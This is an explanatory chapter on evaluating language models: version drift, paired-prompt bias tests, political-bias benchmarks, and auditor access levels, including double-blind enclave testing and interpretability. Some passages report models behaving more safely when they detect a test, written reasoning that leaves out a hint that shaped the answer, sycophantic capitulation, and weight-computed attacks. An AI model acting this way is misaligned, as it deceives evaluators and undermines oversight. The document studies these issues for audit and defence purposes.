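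### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure a change between model versions. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in the March 2023 version to 2.4% in the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. When they tried composite numbers, the March version usually called those prime as well, while the June version usually called everything composite. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that its capability had declined.

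Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. Always answering "prime" or guessing at random would have scored about 50% on this set. The March version must have done something better, so the objection explains only part of the original decline.

Their programming test had a different weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without any editing fell from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the drop was weak evidence of how well the model could program. The formatting would still have broken the software of any company that ran the answers unedited, so a tester should record both whether the answer works as delivered and whether it works once the formatting is removed.

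### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A fair comparison uses the same prompts, settings and grading for both versions, and looks at each prompt separately. Suppose a hospital tests its chatbot on 500 fixed prompts before and after an update, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 430 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 8 | 42 |

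Accuracy has fallen from 90.0% to 87.6%. The 472 prompts on which both versions did equally well or badly contain no evidence about which is better, so McNemar's test ignores them. If the update had made no difference, each of the other 28 prompts would have been as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With b newly wrong and c newly right answers, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144/28 = 5.14

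By an approximate calculation, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Treating the 28 prompts as coin tosses gives an exact value of 3.6%, which is safer to use when so few answers have changed. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.4-point fall is roughly 0.3 to 4.5 points, so the update probably did some harm, but how much is unclear.

If the hospital had kept only the two percentages, it would have had to treat them as coming from two separate samples of 500 prompts. The p-value would then have been about 0.23, and the hospital would probably have dismissed the decline as chance. The paired test also avoids false alarms. When Arnob applied one to the ten identical runs, it detected no change in any pair, even those that differed by three points or more.

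Run-to-run variation makes a real decline harder to detect. If another 30 answers had changed in each direction at random, the counts would be 50 and 38, the net loss would still be 12, and the statistic would drop to 144/88 = 1.64 (p ≈ 0.20). Running each prompt several times on both versions and comparing the prompt's average scores reduces this problem. McNemar's test also assumes that the prompts are independent, so it would overstate the evidence if a bad update made the model fail four versions of the same question. The test assumes a single comparison as well, so a hospital that repeats it every week needs an alarm rule that accounts for repeated testing.

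### Three faults in Claude in 2025

A model's answers can get worse although nobody has touched its weights. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and early September of that year:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic.
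- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.
- A change to the way the software selected tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. As a result, the software sometimes left out the most probable token altogether.

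Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. The company acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because its behavior could depend on which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were switched on.

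A test could easily have missed the routing error in its early weeks. Of 500 test prompts, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if those four answers had all changed from right to wrong and no others had changed, the exact p-value would have been 0.125, too high for most testers to report a decline. Some users could be affected much more than the average, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. An average over all traffic can look almost normal while some customers get poor service for days. Testers should send their prompts through the same route as their users, at different times, and keep separate results for each route.

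Outsiders can run such tests too. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tested the common suspicion that companies quietly weaken their models after launch. The project asked Claude Opus 5.5 2,336 test questions four times each, and the model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. The project then chose 78 of the questions that the model sometimes missed and asked them every day. Accuracy over three successive ten-day periods was 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1%. Neither change was significant, given a standard error of 1.8 points.

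Selecting uncertain questions makes a test very sensitive to small changes in the model's ability. But it also removes most of the questions the model used to get right every time, where a new fault would be obvious. If stray Thai characters started to spoil one easy answer in a hundred, a panel of 78 hard questions could well miss it. A hospital should keep plenty of questions that its chatbot has never failed, as well as difficult ones.

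### How long published findings last

Developers also replace models entirely, so findings about old models may not apply to new ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 finding that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, made up 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up any.

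For each finding, the researchers repeated the original set-up on every model and calculated a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line against the models' release dates and read off its value for 30 September 2026. A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Otherwise it has weakened, persisted or strengthened, depending on the size of the effect.

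| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing package names, losing track of instructions spread over several messages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Model judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference |

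The pattern is encouraging for factual accuracy but less so for judgement, because the findings that no longer hold mostly concern failures of ability that developers can fix through training. The increase in self-preference matters for anyone who plans to use a model to score other models' output.

The trend line can hide large differences between models. If four new models had relative effects of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 (invented numbers), their average would be 0.2, and the finding could count as expired even though one model still had most of the problem. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect can remain strong in some models. An effect can also reverse. Older models preferred research abstracts written by AI, but the fitted trend has since moved past zero towards the opposite preference. A reader who saw only the verdict "expired" for such a trend would think the models had become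 neutral.

The threshold is relative, so an expired problem may still be serious. If the effect in the citation study is simply the share of invented works, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, and no university would accept a literature review with one fake source in nine. The "expired" label alone does not guarantee a lower rate, though current frontier models do much better than 11%.

A verdict also applies only to the original set-up. One expired finding is that models give up correct answers when challenged, yet GPT-5.6 Terra gave up 65% of its correct factual positions in the 25-turn arguments described earlier. Developers may have fixed the problem in short exchanges but not in long ones. Widely cited failures may disappear faster than obscure ones, because developers know about them and the test questions may be in the training text. The 44% is therefore not a good estimate for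 research on language models in general.

Many studies are already out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median age of the tested models was 474 days when the results went online. The annual median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a paper from April 2026 that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on certain exam questions. The only AI system it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

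Some conclusions go out of date faster than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that a single new release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about how far students trust AI may stay useful for much longer. Lessons about method can also outlast results. The prime-number test is useless as evidence about current models, but its design mistake is as easy to make now as it was in 2023.

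A finding can usually be retested on a new model, but it may not be possible to run the old model again. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, four of the eight models were no longer available from the service that had hosted them. An organisation that wants to compare its next system with its present one should therefore save the present system's full answers now, with the prompts, settings, model version and date. If it later finds a grading mistake, it can regrade the old answers, which it couldn't do if it had saved only the percentage score.

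## Testing for bias

A model can be biased even when every answer it gives is accurate, as with the summaries of job applications described earlier. The evidence of bias is the difference between answers, although a single difference could be due to chance.

The same thing happens with politics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a harsh attack on Christianity, and it produced ten headings of criticism. When they asked for the same on Islam, it declined to attack "Islam or any religion" and offered to criticise particular practices instead. Either policy could be reasonable, but the model did not apply the same one to both religions.

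### Comparing paired prompts

The usual test changes one attribute and keeps everything else fixed:

1. Collect realistic prompts, such as past job applications without the applicants' names.
2. Make two versions of each that differ only in the attribute under test. This could be a name, a group or the way a question is framed.
3. Send both versions to the model in separate conversations, with the same settings.
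4. Score both answers on the same scale. The rater may be a person or a model judge, each with biases of its own, and should not know which version produced which answer.
5. Subtract one score from the other in each pair, and average the differences.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 pairs and rates from 1 to 5 how favourable each summary is. Summaries with men's names score 0.12 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 (all invented figures). The 95% confidence interval is

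0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.9/√1000 = 0.12 ± 0.056

or about 0.06 to 0.18. Zero lies outside this range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 pairs the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.30, and the hospital could not tell whether there was any bias.

These figures could arise if the man's summary scored one point higher in 472 pairs, the woman's scored one point higher in 352, and the other 176 tied. Someone who read a dozen pairs would find several that favoured the woman and might well conclude that there was no bias. The average also does not show how much harm the bias does. A gap of 0.12 points matters mainly to applicants close to the cut-off for an interview, so the hospital should also count how many interview decisions change when the name does.

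Like McNemar's test, this calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so 1,000 pairs made from 20 applications would overstate the evidence. An average can also hide biases that cancel out. If the model favours men for surgical posts and women for nursing posts by the same amount, the overall difference is zero, so the hospital needs separate results for each kind of job.

Random variation between answers can also look like bias. It tends to cancel out when the tester averages signed differences, but if a test measures only the size of each difference, even an unbiased model scores above zero. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflicts, therefore subtracts the result for control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between main and control pairs, 2.11 and 1.73, although their control scores were similar to those of other models. Excluding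 pairs with refusals or rejected premises reduced both models' scores substantially, so a tester who discards refusals before comparing answers would miss that part of the bias.

### Advice on new and existing policies

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo used the paired method to test whether chatbots favor whatever is already in place. Their paper, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, appeared in *Environmental Research Communications*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

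The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios from four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, and 28,800 responses in total. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

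*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. Based on the overall percentages, 70% and 34%, they were about twice as likely (70/34 ≈ 2.1). The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a "go ahead" divided by the chance of any other answer. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, calculated as (0.70/0.30)/(0.34/0.66). The published figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario, which usually gives a larger ratio.

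The result is less general than the large number of responses suggests, because they all come from 24 scenarios. The researchers also found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or advice on home heating. A preference for saying no could also explain the result. In the wind turbine example, the chatbot in effect answers "no" both times, first to introducing the pause and then to repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models' moral advice depended on whether a question was framed for a "yes" or a "no". Asking about the existing policy in both forms ("Should we keep it?" and "Should we repeal it?") would help separate the two explanations.

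Some preference for existing policies may also be justified, because repeal has its own drawbacks. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes accepts that favouring the status quo could be good for proven medical advice, but sees it as a problem for climate policy. People have the same tendency. In the experiment behind *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a planned town layout lower than an identical existing one.

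### Political bias in laboratory and outside tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

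Anthropic published the prompts, so Phan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, could run them on newer models. They also built their own test from 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Each pair appears in 20 wordings, such as "Argue that Ronald Reagan is bad". A judge model rates each pair of answers on a three-point scale for differences in framing, such as caveats added to only one side. The framing score is the average rating as a percentage, and higher is better.

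| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's pairs) | Framing score | Position on a left–right axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | Excluded because of refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | +3.0 |

The two tests rank the models in nearly the same order but give very different scores. Claude Opus 4.7's 90% on one test, seen alone, would suggest to a buyer that there is little left to fix, but its 39.3% on the other suggests frequent differences in framing. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary political answers that are biased.

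The framing score also depends on whether the paired subjects are equivalent. The test pairs "Systemic Racism" with "Rugged Individualism" and asks the model to explain how good each is. A model that is more reluctant to praise systemic racism is not obviously biased, but the difference can lower its score.

Results can also change with the product. When Phan and colleagues added the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic gives Claude on its website, Opus 4.7's framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. They call the helpfulness measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would presumably score the same as one that partly helped both.

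The study also tests for racial bias. It makes the small model Qwen3-14B choose between outcomes for different numbers of people, then calculates how many people of one race the model treats as equal to a given number of white people. The choices implied a lower value for every non-white group, and the rates differed from one-to-one by a factor of about 38 on average. After the model was trained on about 1,000 prompts to make its political answers more consistent, the factor fell to about 3. These are forced choices about hypothetical lives, so they do not predict how the model would treat job applicants, for example.

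OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores each answer separately. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from liberal to conservative and are emotionally charged at both ends. A model judge penalises faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics (an invented figure), up to 1% of those could show signs of bias. A judge that sees one answer at a time would also miss cases like the two replies about religion.

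In October 2026 Anthropic reported that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on its own test of even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run website, found no pair count, grader or confidence interval for that result. The site's own test rated two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. This is weak support for the 99% figure, because a model with a true rate of 92% would pass all 36 about 5% of the time.

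Most of these tests are in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading procedure to 12,318 pairs of texts from 11 models in 16 languages, and the judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Every model was least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, so switching models would not remove the problem. Three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, but agreed on which topics were worst.

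A separate analysis measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own arguments for and against a position. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of the total variation was among differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single neutral text is a poor guide to a model's position.

Tests that start from a blank conversation also miss personalisation. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. According to preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Averaging over all users could hide this effect,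 because answers shifted in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But in an experiment that told models to name one candidate without hedging, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) notes OpenAI's objection that the experiment used a developer interface and does not reflect ChatGPT. These results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal a preference that the product rarely expresses, though it does not show how often users encounter that preference.

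### Disagreement about what counts as unbiased

A paired test checks for equal treatment, meaning that changing the name does not change the answer. Some people want equal outcomes, with each group getting favourable results at the same rate, and others want the most accurate answer for each person. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold a required certificate. A model that recommends all the certificate holders and nobody else is accurate and passes the name test, but it recommends 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. If it recommended 40 of each, outcomes would be equal, but it would reject at least ten men with the certificate and recommend at least ten women without it. Someone who thinks women had less access to the training may still prefer equal outcomes.

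Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women, so a model that gave everyone the same range would pass a paired test and misinform patients. The same conflict arises when models describe what groups believe. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models underestimated Black Americans' climate beliefs relative to survey data. Predicting the same opinion for every group would not fix this, because the prediction would be wrong wherever the groups differ.

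Two standards in the table above give opposite results for Grok 4.3. Phan and colleagues placed models on a left–right axis by making them choose between American policy proposals and comparing their choices with the simulated preferences of politicians. Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Grok 4.3, at +3.0, is closer to the middle than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it is the least biased of the three by the standard of centrism. It is the most biased by the standard of even-handedness, scoring 53% against 90% for each of the others. Both findings can be true because a model with moderate policy preferences may still help one side more than the other. The positions on the axis are approximate, however, because a language model simulated the politicians and the researchers counted Claude's refusals as even splits.

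The political centre also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a Swedish analysis of about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 issues. Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The same positions could be far from the centre in the United States.

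For now, developers mostly choose the standards for their own tests. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Its choice also has a political context. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Andrew Hall and two co-authors propose asking users instead. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Asking users measures whether they trust the answers, but they may see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

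The model used as judge can also change the standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second judge, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A hospital should therefore write down its standard, with a few scored examples, before it sees any results. Otherwise it could choose a standard that its model already passes.

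## Evaluating a model whose workings are hidden

Most of the tests described so far, including the paired prompts for bias, need only the text a model produces. The tester sends prompts and scores the answers without seeing how the model produced them. Such a test can show that a hospital's chatbot gives the wrong dose in one answer out of fifty, but usually not why, and it can miss a fault that none of its questions trigger.

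### Withheld information and unexplained computation

The provider has some of the information that an evaluator cannot see, and could publish it. This includes the weights, the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), and the date of the last update, even if the provider didn't announce it.

Other facts about a model are unknown even to its provider. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, contrasts neural networks with older scientific models written as equations. A parameter in those equations typically relates to a property of the thing being modelled, so a scientist can often trace an error to one parameter and correct it. In a neural network with billions of weights, it is unclear whether any single weight represents anything.

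Suppose the hospital's chatbot refuses to discuss a common painkiller. The provider can quickly find the cause if the system prompt forbids the subject, but may have to guess like everyone else if the refusal comes from training.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies evaluations by what the evaluator can see. The table follows this scheme and adds some of the tests and detectors discussed earlier.

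| Access | What the evaluator gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any prompt | Question sets, paired prompts, repeated runs, handwritten attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Token entropy, attacks guided by probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Activation probes, attacks calculated from the weights, tracing of internal mechanisms, retraining that brings out hidden abilities |
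| Outside-the-box | Documentation, training data, source code, the developer's own test results | Searches of the training data for test questions or biased material, checks on the developer's methods |

Outside-the-box access complements white-box access rather than simply ranking above it. An evaluator with only the weights cannot look up what was in the training data, and one with only the documents cannot query the model.

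An attack is an input designed to make a model fail. Software with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to failure, rather than guessing. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Evaluators without the weights can sometimes calculate attacks on an open model and then use them on the model they are testing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who did this.

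Casper and colleagues also use sycophancy to illustrate the value of white-box access. Suppose a tester wants to show that a model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. A tester who sees only the model's text can only collect examples in which it did not adapt. Access to the activations also lets the tester train a probe on them to detect whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model may well lack the information it would need to adapt its answers.

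But this only helps if the probe fails. A capable model that has just read "I'm a lifelong Republican" almost certainly carries that information in its activations, because it needs the information to follow the conversation. A successful probe would not show that the information changes the answers, so the tester would have to go back to comparing texts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also lists its advantages. The same test works on models of any design, and it measures the behaviour that users will get. The second advantage disappears if a model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that some models can tell tests from real use and may behave more safely in tests, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access.

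How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to find out. Suppose a hospital draws 3,000 real requests at random and finds no serious errors in the answers. It can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce a sample with none only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This test requires no access to the model's weights, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, so it offers little assurance against someone searching for a phrasing that makes the model fail.

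### Why providers withhold information

Developing a frontier model takes an enormous investment, and a competitor who copied its weights would get much of the benefit for free. Criminals could also misuse leaked weights by training away the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues add that companies have reason to limit auditors' access because a thorough audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits.

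The risk of leaks is real but manageable. A provider can run an evaluator's analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave them, or invite evaluators to a secure room on site, as nuclear plants do with international inspectors. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for deeper access, with safeguards that protect both the provider's model and the evaluator.

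*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and no payment that depends on the findings.

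They also want evaluators to disclose what access they had. A finding of no problems is much weaker evidence after a week of sending prompts than after a year with the weights and internal records. AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by former OpenAI employees, has proposed four levels of audit that would show this difference. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the lowest level takes a few weeks and uses limited non-public information, while the highest continues for years with full access to internal information.

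### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that many products can be built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about such models, from the sources of their training data to their policies for users. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

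The average fell sharply from the previous edition, but the method changed too:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The average score was highest in 2024, when every company wrote its own report. Much of that year's rise came from companies disclosing things they had never published before. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that, in the latest edition, the three top scorers wrote their own reports, while the researchers compiled those for the bottom three. This may mean that secretive companies don't bother to write reports, or that outsiders miss some of what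 a company has disclosed.

The 2025 edition also revised the scoring criteria for the first time and added companies. The additions cannot explain the whole decline, because the scores of several companies in both editions also fell. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta wrote its own report both times, so a change in who compiled it doesn't explain the drop, although the new criteria could be part of the reason.

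The clearest evidence of a real decline in transparency is that companies have stopped publishing some information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency has probably fallen, but it is uncertain by how much.

Publishing a model's weights does not make its developer transparent in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published the weights of their models in the index but averaged only 30. A high transparency score does not mean that a model is accurate, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its models hallucinate less than OpenAI's. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, and this gap matters for every test score.

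### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for roughly half of 31 models. Keeping the questions private helps only until the evaluator sends them to the provider's servers. The provider may promise not to store them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise.

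In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test a proprietary model without showing it the questions beforehand or showing the evaluator the weights. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, this was the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. It used an enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Somewhat simplified, the procedure is as follows:

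1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud server. That party can switch it off, but has no other special privileges.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that derives from numbers burned into the chip at the factory. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
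4. The provider sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Each reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the results go to whichever party the two have agreed on.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way with safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group, that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, had tried a similar set-up with Anthropic and the British government's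 AI safety institute in 2024, but only with an old public model and public questions.

The evaluators still had to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to work together to break the enclave's security. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test. Google's own services signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running, and the evaluators could not independently rebuild every part of that software to check it.

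Some of Google's proprietary code also could not be inspected, because replacing it with open code would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. But the evaluators had to rely on Google to run and vouch for the system that kept their questions secret from Google. The guarantee of secrecy would be much stronger if an independent cloud company ran the system and an independent verifier vouched for it.

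Trask and colleagues report no test scores, since their pilot was meant to try out the procedure. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, so the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The largest models would also need many connected machines, whereas the pilot used one graphics chip.

A double-blind test of this kind is still a black-box test, because the evaluator sees only the model's answers. It makes the score more trustworthy but does not explain it. The fingerprint alone also does not show that customers get the same weights, system prompt and filters as the evaluator. The main benefit is that the questions stay secret after use, so an evaluator can reuse them on the next version of the model and be fairly confident that any improvement does not come from training on them.

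### Whether a model can explain its own answers

A model's workings would be much easier to examine if the model could accurately describe how it reached an answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text often looks like a record of the process. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, which is a different sense of the word from faithfulness to a source document.

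*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning mention what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models usually gave different reasons for the answer.

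Both models are now old, and the test may exaggerate the problem. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation may be impossible without written steps, and those steps must then include at least some of the calculation. Newer models need such steps less often, however. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what frontier models do.

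Written reasoning is therefore more useful when it reveals a problem than when it does not. In its reasoning about the traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreeing a lie, which is good evidence that it had the right answer available. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it would have been only weak evidence that the answer was sincere. A doctor who asks a chatbot why it recommends a dose should treat the reply as a list of claims to check, not as a report on how the chatbot chose the dose.

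### Tracing why a model declines to answer

Researchers with white-box access can study a model's computation directly instead of asking the model about it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features strengthened or suppressed one another as the model produced an answer.

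In one test, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model answered "basketball" to the first question and declined to answer the second. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that were active by default. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed them, which allowed the model to answer. An unfamiliar name did not trigger this suppression, so the model declined.

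The researchers then tested this explanation by switching on the features for a known answer during the question about Batkin, and the model said that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only that information is present, because it shows that changing the features changes the answer.

The mechanism may also explain some hallucinations. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous paper by other people. The name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model lacked the specific fact. If so, the risk is greatest for people and subjects that a model has encountered but has little information about. A hospital could test for this without access to the weights by asking about many moderately obscure drugs.

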